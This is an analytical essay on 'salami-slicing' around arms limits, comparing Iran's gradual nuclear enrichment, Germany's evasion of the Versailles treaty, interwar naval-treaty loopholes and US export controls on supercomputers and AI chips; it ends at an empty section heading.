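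Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The fighting ended two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. UN sanctions returned in September. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a war that a ceasefire halted in April. A memorandum agreed in June soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and talks remained deadlocked at the start of December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

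In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were or how much of the material had survived. It was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Slicing or bargaining

Samore distinguishes three routes to a bomb. A state can "break out" by rushing to produce bomb material at its known plants, "sneak out" by building secret ones, or "creep out" by gradually expanding its known plants under inspection. Creeping out is a form of salami-slicing, and Samore argues that Iran chose it after 2018 because it improved the country's bargaining position and nuclear capability without provoking a strong reaction.

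The best evidence for this reading is that Iran seems to have chosen the size of its steps based on the response it expected. In 2019 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, noted reports that Iran would not enrich uranium past 5 per cent, and inferred that Iran wanted to keep Europe from joining the United States in ending the UN resolution endorsing the deal.

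Iran described the same steps as lawful responses to an American breach of the deal. The deal's text records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". China sided with Iran at the Security Council in 2025, arguing that American pressure had left Iran no choice. Iran also said repeatedly that it would return to the limits if the other parties met their commitments. In April 2021 Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic agency, told reporters that undoing the breaches would take two to three months, according to The Iran Primer.

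Iran's conduct in 2019 fits this account fairly well. Iran waited a year before its first breach, announced its plan and said what would make it stop. Those who use salami tactics usually prefer to go unnoticed, but Iran needed the other parties to notice and react because it wanted sanctions relief from them.

Iran's promise to reverse course became less convincing over time. It could dilute its uranium or send it abroad and dismantle centrifuges, as it had after 2015, but its engineers would still know how to run the advanced machines. In 2021 Albright and Burkhard, in *Iran's Recent, Irreversible Nuclear Advances*, put breakout time at about a month and argued that some of the progress was permanent. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that a one-year breakout time might soon be impossible to restore.

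The two readings are compatible, since a government can intend to trade its gains for sanctions relief and to keep them if no offer comes. Nobody can tell which outcome Iran preferred, because the deal was never revived and Iran's promise was never tested.

### The five conditions

Three of the five conditions in *Salami Tactics* fit Iran's case well, at least until 2024. Retaliation was difficult because the Europeans risked losing both the talks and the inspections, and the United States had already reimposed the sanctions it had lifted. The steps were easy to carry out. Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister, boasted in 2022 that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent in a few days. Iran could also expect further gains, either more bargaining power or a shorter path to a bomb.

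Iran's steps only partly met the condition that a step should be hard to reverse. The knowledge Iran gained was permanent, but its plants and uranium were not, as Iran repeatedly said. This reassured other governments about its aims, but also gave them reason to think that pressure might undo what Iran had done.

The case fits the remaining condition, that the defender should have little fear of further steps, poorly because Iran publicly announced that more steps were coming. In the model, expecting further steps makes retaliation more attractive, so the other parties' restraint has to be explained by the drawbacks of responding and their hope of a deal.

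By 2025, retaliating against Iran's enrichment had become less risky, at least for Israel. Israeli air strikes in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, and Israel's war in Lebanon had weakened Hezbollah, the ally best placed to strike back on Iran's behalf. Meanwhile, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was growing, so Israel had more to lose by waiting. Both changes favour retaliation in the model.

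### Last slice or accumulated stock

Iran had reached 60 per cent enrichment four years before the strikes, so a new level of enrichment does not explain their timing. However, its stock had grown tenfold since May 2022, from less than enough for one bomb to enough for ten. This growth mattered more than breakout time suggests, because breakout time measures only how soon Iran could produce enough uranium for a first bomb, and that had been a matter of weeks since 2022.

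When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the attack, he justified it by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons. The second claim, which would make the strikes a response to a final slice, is disputed. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The public record supports the claim about the stock better than the claim about new steps.

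Iran had also stayed below the clearest red line. Samore cites a report that the United States and Israel had informally agreed to act if Iran enriched uranium to 90 per cent or began building a weapon. Iran never declared 90 per cent enrichment. It accumulated uranium enriched to just below that level for four years, and Israel attacked anyway. Staying below a red line protects a state using salami-slicing tactics only as long as the defender is willing to wait for the line to be crossed.

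Stockpiling carries a particular risk because other governments can respond to the total instead of to the latest addition. Each month of Iran's production was too small to start a war over, but the IAEA reported the running total.

Slicing gave Iran a much shorter path to a bomb and several years without a decisive response. It did not bring lasting relief from sanctions, and it ended with Iran's main enrichment plants destroyed or severely damaged. The attacks also had a drawback for the attackers, because inspectors have since lost track of the uranium. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain at one site, which would be enough for four or five weapons.

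### Why snapback took years

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal foresaw that Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions on Iran, so they wrote a procedure, known as snapback, that a veto could not block. According to UN News (2025), any party to the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member that wanted sanctions could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution.

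A state still had to start the procedure. The United States tried in August 2020, but most Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so when it left the deal. That left Britain, France and Germany as the only countries likely to use it.

The three governments had reasons to wait at each step. Snapback restored all the old UN sanctions at once, so it was a severe response to a few hundred extra kilograms of low-enriched uranium. They could use it only once, and would then have no similar threat left. In 2021 they feared that using it would damage the Vienna talks. Even in 2025, observers expected Iran to reduce cooperation with inspectors, and possibly to leave the NPT, if sanctions returned.

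The three governments had to decide because the snapback mechanism would expire that October, as Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported. After that, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The governments started the procedure in late August, more than six years after Iran's first breach and two months after the bombing. They still offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

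On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia could not use its veto to block snapback, but it rejected the whole procedure and could still refuse to enforce the sanctions. Its envoy said that the UN restrictions would lapse on 18 October, as TASS's *Anti-Iranian sanctions, snapback mechanism to lose relevance on October 18* (2025) reported.

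The IAEA Board was just as slow to report the June 2025 finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, as its rules required. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists five meetings at which the Board delayed the report to give Iran more time. The Board voted 23 to 3 to send it in September 2026. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action the Council might take on it.

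## Arms limits between the world wars

Iran enriched uranium at plants that inspectors could visit, so other governments could track how its steps added up. Germany had made such tracking much harder after the First World War by spreading forbidden work across several countries and many civilian organisations. In the same years, the main naval powers accepted limits on the size of their warships, but their designers built up to those limits and sometimes quietly exceeded them.

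### Submarines from The Hague

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Other countries were still free to buy submarines that Germans had designed, as long as they were built outside Germany. In July 1922 the Krupp and Vulcan shipyards set up a design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, its engineers worked under Hans Techel, who had led Krupp's submarine design team since 1907.

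The German navy funded the office, and Karl Bartenbach, a former submarine officer, helped run it. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, IvS worked with Turkey, Spain and the Soviet Union before it began building boats at a Finnish shipyard in 1926. The limits on Germany did not apply to any of these countries. The Netherlands hosted an engineering firm and Finland was buying submarines for its own coast, so each could treat its part as ordinary business. A country that hosts a chip buyer's foreign subsidiary may do the same today.

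The German navy kept its designers in practice this way for more than a decade. Its first new U-boats entered service in 1935, a few months after Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits, and followed a design that IvS had tested in Finland.

### Pilots and tanks in the Soviet Union

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to work with Soviet Russia. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* explains that no other European state was as hostile to the post-war order. In 1922 the two countries made secret military agreements, one of which created a centre at Lipetsk to train German pilots and test German aircraft.

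*Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how the army hid the centre at Lipetsk. The army "discharged" officers while they trained there. The centre had its own customs office so parts could avoid the usual German border posts, and aircraft flew in disguised as mail planes. The army later opened a tank school near Kazan, and the German firms that built trial tanks for it called them tractors.

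### Civilian flying

A Commercial Flying School opened publicly in Germany in 1922 and gave future military pilots their first training. The Defence Ministry disguised its aviation staff as an inspectorate of weapons schools. This staff placed 120 former army and navy pilots in the state airline, Lufthansa, and in squadrons that flew advertisements. Gordon writes that officials paid for the secret programmes by overstating the cost of items like parts and labour in the public budget and moving the surplus.

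Germany concealed much of its rearmament, but its approach was closer to salami-slicing when it obtained the Allies' consent. German officials argued that the country should be allowed aircraft for mail, advertising and sport, and the Allies relaxed the rules for low-performance aircraft. In 1926 the Paris Air Agreement let Germany build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records, and the army tested aircraft based on those designs at Lipetsk. Gliding clubs, which the treaty did not restrict, introduced many young Germans to flying. Each of these activities had a respectable civilian purpose, and none amounted to an air force.

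In this case, Germany left records of its intentions. Scherff's *Annotated table of contents of a history of the German navy*, a document from the Nuremberg trials, outlines a history that includes the navy's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and its secret rearmament.

### The inspectors leave

Allied inspectors in Germany, working under the Inter-Allied Control Commission, carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924. But they had to work through a liaison group in the German Defence Ministry that obstructed them whenever it could. The group's own commander had been shocked that the Allies allowed it to exist. Staff at many sites knew in advance that inspectors were coming. The inspectors also lost time on rumours, including one about prams that could be reassembled as machine guns.

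Anthony Fokker, a Dutch aircraft maker, smuggled 120 of his D.VII fighters and 400 engines out of Germany by train, and left a few airframes behind so that Allied inspectors would not suspect anything was missing. Their commission also had no authority in The Hague or Lipetsk.

The Allies withdrew the commission on 31 January 1927. The commission stated in its final report that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything it could to get around the inspections. Gordon writes that the report contained no conclusive proof of deceit and seems to have had no effect in London or Paris. The League of Nations took over monitoring, according to a New York Journal of Books review of *Spying on the Reich*, a book on Allied intelligence. In practice, the only foreign observers left were military attachés, and the German authorities controlled where they travelled.

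### From concealment to bluff

Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, divided German rearmament into three periods. In the first, from 1919 to 1926, Germany evaded arms control while inspectors were in the country.

From 1927 to 1935 Germany rearmed on a larger scale but still tried to hide it. It built airfields in areas that attachés seldom visited, using 10 million reichsmarks from a secret "blue" budget. In 1932 the Defence Ministry made its lists of officers secret, because they would have shown that the army and navy had more officers than Versailles allowed. After coming to power in 1933, the Nazi government also invented threats. It falsely announced that foreign bombers had dropped leaflets on Berlin, and Hitler used the story to argue that Germany was defenceless.

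In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was reintroducing conscription. From then until 1939 Germany exaggerated its strength. The air force flew transport planes painted to look like bombers and new fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. It showed foreigners a very fast, hand-built Do 17 bomber, but the mass-produced version was considerably slower. The He 111 had first appeared as an airliner, with a smoking lounge where the military version would have its bomb bay.

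Even this stage was only partly open. In 1936 the published budget showed about 340 million reichsmarks, while a secret budget that reflected real spending more accurately came to over 3 billion.

### Why the Allies let it pass

The Allies knew a good deal about German rearmament from the commission's report and from newspapers. In January 1934 the Berlin correspondent of The Times wrote that there could be no doubt about Germany's intention to rearm. But the Allies had no reliable measure of how far rearmament had got, and they did not want to find out. British estimates of German air strength stayed low for years. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter offers an explanation that Gordon considers very plausible, which is that higher estimates would have forced the government to do something officials did not want to do.

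After the 1935 announcement, British estimates went from too low to too high within months. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German aircraft factories and reported that Germany was too strong for Britain and France to challenge. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took this assessment with him to the Munich conference in 1938.

In terms of Maass's model, each German step in the 1920s seemed to harm the Allies too little to justify a response, and by the late 1930s responding seemed likely to harm them too much. German deception contributed to both judgments, first by hiding what the Allies stood to lose and then by exaggerating the harm a war would do them. This left the Allies only a short period in which they could both see the danger and believe that they could stop it.

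Deception was only part of the explanation. In 1927, when the German army was still weak, the commission warned the Allies about Germany's aims, but they did not act. Better intelligence might have made little difference to governments that preferred not to confront Germany.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the text, which limited the total tonnage of each member's capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. The long-run limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry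 guns larger than 16 inches.

The treaty also had to define a capital ship. The negotiators included any new warship over 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches, except aircraft carriers. They left the number of smaller ships unlimited. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the negotiators dropped the idea of a total because the argument over smaller ships had become so heated. They based the 10,000-ton line on the British Hawkins-class cruisers.

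The 10,000-ton maximum was large for a cruiser at the time. *Treaty Cruiser* lists the cruisers then under construction at 7,500 tons for the United States and 8,000 for France. But a navy that kept building 8,000-ton cruisers now risked meeting 10,000-ton ones in battle, so the maximum soon became the normal size. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* (2020) describes a competition in these "treaty cruisers" and in submarines, neither of which had a limit on total tonnage.

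A 10,000-ton cruiser broke no rule, and the navies that built them had no forbidden goal. Still, the Washington treaty of 1922 had shifted part of the arms race from battleships to cruisers, the largest class of warship whose numbers it did not limit. The members tried to fix this in the London treaty of 1930, which divided cruisers into two groups, according to whether they had guns larger than 6.1 inches, and set totals for both.

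| | Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships | 143,500 tons |
| British Commonwealth | 15 ships | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 12 ships | 100,450 tons |

France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty, which limited the totals for three navies. Naval Gazing (2019) attributes the agreement partly to the world economic crisis, which had left governments short of money for ships. Because the treaty could not bind countries outside this part, it allowed a member to exceed its total if construction by one of them threatened the member's security. The other two members could then build in proportion.

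### Japan's small carrier

The Washington treaty also limited aircraft carriers, allowing Japan a total of 81,000 tons. By the late 1920s, two large ships converted into carriers had used about two-thirds of that. But the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Smaller ones did not count towards the total, so under the treaty Japan could build as many of them as it liked.

In November 1929 a shipyard in Yokohama began work on Ryūjō, a carrier of about 8,000 tons. Five months later the London treaty ended the exemption for small carriers. Its new definition of an aircraft carrier, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covered any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Japan finished Ryūjō but completed no more carriers of that type.

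The other members changed a definition before the ship was launched, at a conference that was meeting anyway, so they did not have to accuse Japan of anything or punish it. This was much easier than undoing a finished programme, though it required Japan's agreement.

Ryūjō was also a poor ship. While she was under construction, the navy doubled her planned number of aircraft to 48, so the designers had to put a second hangar on top of the first. This made the narrow hull top-heavy, and within about a year of completion the ship was back in the dockyard. After two rebuilds she displaced about 10,400 tons, more than the old threshold that had determined her size.

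After the London treaty closed one gap, Japan looked for others. The treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan designed a class of heavily armed torpedo boats to fit that limit. One of them, Tomozuru, capsized in rough weather in March 1934. The treaty's new definition of a carrier still covered only ships designed exclusively for aircraft, which left out ships that could be converted later. In 1933 Japan began building Taigei, a submarine support ship whose hull could be converted into a carrier. Japan began the conversion after the attack on Pearl Harbor and took nearly a year to finish it.

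A later naval treaty, signed in London in 1936, also dealt with this problem. The definition in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* covers ships "designed or adapted primarily" for aircraft, so it would include conversions. Japan, whose ships had shown the need for the improved rule, had already walked out of the talks and was not bound by it.

### Heavier than declared

The treaties measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully equipped for war but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Governments reported the figures themselves, and unlike some later missile treaties, these did not provide for inspectors. The table compares the limit for four classes of ship with the ships' actual standard displacement.

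| Class | Limit for each ship | Actual displacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensacola, American cruiser | 10,000 tons | 9,100 tons | −9% |
| Myōkō, Japanese cruiser | 10,000 tons | about 11,600 tons | +16% |
| Mogami, Japanese cruiser | 10,000 tons | about 11,000 tons | +10% |
| Lexington, American carrier | 33,000 tons | 36,000 tons | +9% |

Japan fit more tonnage into its light cruiser allowance by understating the weight of its four Mogami-class ships. It reported each at 8,500 tons, or 34,000 tons in total, but together they weighed about 44,000 tons. Each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest that a light cruiser could have. From 1939, after the limits had expired, the navy replaced these with ten 8-inch guns, a change that the designers had planned for. This gave Japan four more heavy cruisers than the London treaty would have allowed.

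The United States exceeded the treaty's limit for its Lexington-class carriers by reading one clause generously. The clause let members add up to 3,000 tons to existing capital ships and carriers for protection against air and submarine attack. American officials applied it to the two Lexingtons, which were still under construction on hulls originally meant for battlecruisers. Generous readings like this weaken a government's position when it objects to similar readings by others.

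Some of the extra weight was probably unplanned. Ryūjō gained much of its extra weight in repairs that made it safer, and an outsider could not easily have told a deliberate overrun from a design that had grown heavier during construction. Either way, an extra 1,000 tons on a cruiser gave another navy little reason to give up a treaty that also limited battleships.

### The battleship holiday

Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes* describes the Washington treaty as something of a farce that began to crumble after twelve years. Still, the treaty had a considerable effect on battleships. Its schedules required the United States to give up 13 unfinished capital ships, Japan six unfinished and eight planned ones, and Britain four that were under construction or planned. The United States and Japan each converted two of the hulls into carriers. A US Navy history calls this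 a perhaps unintended consequence of the treaty, which encouraged members to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped.

The treaty also stopped most new construction of capital ships for ten years, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936. Britain began two permitted battleships in 1922. After that, Britain, the United States and Japan started no more capital ships for 14 years. Tight budgets might have slowed the race anyway, but all three had been building or planning large new ships when they signed.

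Small violations did not undo the limits on battleships. A 35,000-ton battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch, and nobody can assemble one from permitted cruisers. The limits held best for ships that were large, visible and impossible to divide, and less well for cruisers, which could be a tenth heavier than declared without looking very different.

### After the limits ended

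Both sets of limits ended when a member openly abandoned them. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936. Less than a year later Japan began building Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

Japan's earlier evasions were small compared with Yamato. According to the figures in the table, the eight cruisers of the Myōkō and Mogami classes exceeded their individual limits by a total of about 10,500 tons, while Yamato alone exceeded the old battleship limit by more than 25,000. Slicing had given Japan somewhat better cruisers and some hulls it could convert later, but it could not have produced a ship like Yamato while the treaty was in force.

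In Germany the earlier steps mattered more because they preserved skills. The pilots trained through Lipetsk and the commercial schools were enough to staff a rapidly growing air force, according to Gordon, and the submarine designers had working plans ready. But the German air ministry seems to have been unprepared for Hitler's 1935 announcement, and mass production of the military He 111 began only afterwards. Secret and disguised work shortened the time Germany needed to rearm, but Germany built most of the weapons after it stopped pretending to comply.

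The comparison between Versailles and the naval treaties has limits. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39*, a study of the period's agreements, calls drawing conclusions from such varied cases "a hazardous undertaking". One difference is that the victors imposed Versailles on Germany, which never accepted its purpose, while the naval powers negotiated limits that most of them wanted. The naval powers therefore had regular conferences where they could fix a definition with the consent of the country that had exploited it. The Allies had no similar way to fix Versailles, and the changes they did agree to, such as the Paris Air Agreement, weakened it.

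## Export limits on computers and AI chips

A limit on computing power can become obsolete within a few years because ordinary machines keep getting faster, whereas a 10,000-ton limit on cruisers meant much the same in 1936 as in 1922. The United States has limited exports of powerful computers since the Cold War and exports of AI chips to China since 2022. Both limits applied to individual machines or chips, and buyers could get much of the restricted capability from products below the limit.

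To sell a product above these limits, an exporter must ask the Commerce Department for a licence, which the department may refuse. China never agreed to the rules, so a Chinese engineer who gets good results from permitted chips is not breaking a promise.

### A limit that rose a thousandfold

In the 1990s American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that in 1992 the Commerce Department required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Its limit for civilian buyers rose repeatedly, and its limit for military buyers was lower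 until 2000.

| Announced | Limit above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials usually set the limit just above what they expected manufacturers to sell in bulk. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000.

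Technical progress accounts for much of the increase, but the industry also pushed for it. Computer makers wrote to the government in August 2001 asking for a higher limit, and told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be sold in large numbers. The government set the limit at 190,000 MTOPS to match such a server. GAO, the audit office of Congress, checked the ten companies that the president had named as suppliers and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one was making the machine. Demand was also small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

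Congress had tried to slow the increases. From 1998, the president had to report to it on every change, covering all military uses of computers between the old and new limits. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known uses of machines up to 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Another law required the Defense Department to assess the cumulative effect of licensed exports, but not of computers below the limit, which buyers could link together without a license.

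### Many permitted machines

In a cluster, engineers connect ordinary computers through a network and divide a problem among them. By 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the government set the following year. Manufacturers were then preparing a four-processor machine rated at about 24,000 MTOPS. Three of these machines would have matched the cluster if their ratings are simply added, and none would have needed a licence.

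A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that Chinese buyers were linking smaller American computers into clusters to get more computing power. A research centre in India already had a cluster, and staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build them. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

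A buyer could also enlarge a single machine in stages. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of the Cox committee's published findings, cites a Defense Department study that warned of this. The buyer could notify the Commerce Department of a computer below the 7,000 MTOPS limit and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS each. The additions required no notice, even if they took the machine over the limit. This would be salami-slicing in the strict sense if the buyer planned it from the start.

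The Los Alamos staff said running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance computer. The State Department disagreed, arguing that clustering had made control impossible.

In 2001, the government gave clustering as a reason for raising the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. GAO argued against the 2002 increase on the grounds that clusters were weak, so a higher limit would let China and others buy machines that they had struggled to build. Because clusters were a mediocre substitute for a supercomputer, they undermined the limit mostly by helping to persuade officials to release better machines.

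### The shrinking range for a limit

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study of whether any useful limit still existed. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) reasoned that a limit has to lie between two values. Computers below the lower value are so small, cheap and common that no government can control where they go. The upper value is the computing power needed for important military work, because a higher limit would allow the export of computers capable of that work.

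In mid-1995 the lower value was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses started at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, so a limit between those levels still made sense. But the lower value was expected to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the starting point of both groups.

Even this forecast was probably too optimistic about export controls, because Goodman and colleagues had barely considered clustering. They recommended a separate study of networked computers and a review of the limit at least once a year. They wrote that officials tended to put off reviews until the industry applied enough pressure.

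Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". A 2001 report from the American nuclear weapons agency judged that any computer above an effective 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapon designers. By 2002 the new limit was far too high to withhold much. Computers at or below it could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

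### The 2006 measure

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure it had agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the formula. It counts only high-precision calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to a long list of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others.

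The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. Because of the weighting, a vector supercomputer reached the limit at about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary machine at 2.5. The United States acknowledged in the rule that Chinese clusters built from commodity parts were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. It stopped trying to withhold computing power that China could assemble itself, and concentrated on restricting specialised machines that China could not easily copy.

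The new measure took effect more than ten years after the 1995 study warned that the old one was becoming a poor guide. The 2006 formula was also badly suited to the AI development that followed, because it leaves out the low-precision calculations that developers mostly use to train models.

### The A800 and the H800

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, a chip needed a licence if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, scored 15,832.

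The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to avoid meeting only one. It kept the performance scores and lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. It announced the resulting chip, the A800, about a month after the rule, and in March 2023 it marketed the H800, a similar version of the H100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*.

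The link-speed condition was meant to make clusters of permitted chips less useful for training large models. Developers train these models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips waiting. But engineers can reduce the waiting by rearranging the work so that less data has to travel. SemiAnalysis judged the A800 and H800 nearly identical to the originals in real AI work, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

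According to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia had developed the chips legally, and Commerce Department officials similarly thought the chips could provide "nearly comparable" training capability.

### The density rule and the H20

The department changed the test on 17 October 2023, a year after the first rule and seven months after Nvidia began marketing the H800. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its score was 4,800 or more, whatever the speed of its links. The department also added a second test based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

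Officials added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the total power of one restricted chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. For example, a maker could divide a chip of 810 square millimetres with a score of 4,800 into three chips of 270 square millimetres that score 1,600 each, well below the main limit. Each piece would still have a density of 5.93, and the rule restricted any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

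Officials also created a lower tier for weaker chips, whose sellers had to notify the government before exporting them to China. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip fell into this tier if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the density test was "designed to preempt future workarounds".

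Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) described the rule as a signal to chip designers not to bother making high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover those chips too. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the chip let China do AI, she would put export controls on it the next day.

Nvidia still made another chip for China, the H20. It scored 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below the threshold of 3.2, so it fell outside even the lower tier. Since the rule no longer measured link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 also read data from its memory faster than the H100 did.

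The second rule still restricted chips much more than the first. The H20 had 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, so a developer would need nearly seven to match one H100. This was a severe handicap for training. It mattered less for inference, because the 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed, which often constrains text generation more than processing power does. The chip has to read much of the model from memory for each new word.

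### The reversals of 2025 and the H200

In April 2025, 18 months after the density rule, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence because of its memory and link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. So the risk that Rhodium Group had described was real, but Nvidia had already been selling the H20 for more than a year.

The new restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

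In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Its score is 15,832, more than three times the 2022 limit. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let it consider licences for China case by case for chips with scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below a set level. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the result as a broad relaxation, accompanied by a 25 per cent tariff.

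| Rule | Limit | Chip | Capability compared with the H100 | Time before the government closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | H800: score 15,832, links 400 GB/s | Nearly the same in AI work | 12 months |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, with lower limits for dense chips | H20: score 2,368, density 2.9 | 15% of the processing power, faster memory | 18 months, then reversed after 3 |
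| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences below a score of 21,000 | H200: score 15,832 | Same processing power, faster memory | None, since the government allowed the chip |

Nvidia designed the earlier chips to fit under a limit, but not the H200. The government permitted the H200 knowing what it could do. A better definition of a restricted chip would not have prevented this, just as a better measure of computer performance would not have stopped the president from raising the limit in 2002.

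American policy was still inconsistent in April 2026, with the administration relaxing controls on some chips while the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of bills to tighten them. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their AI chips stayed in authorised locations. Chatham House argues that these shifts make it hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, even though the controls depend on their cooperation.

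The Chip Security Act mainly targets smuggling, which breaks the rules outright. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000 in 2023. If SemiAnalysis's figure is right, Nvidia legally sold China several times as many A800s and H800s.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

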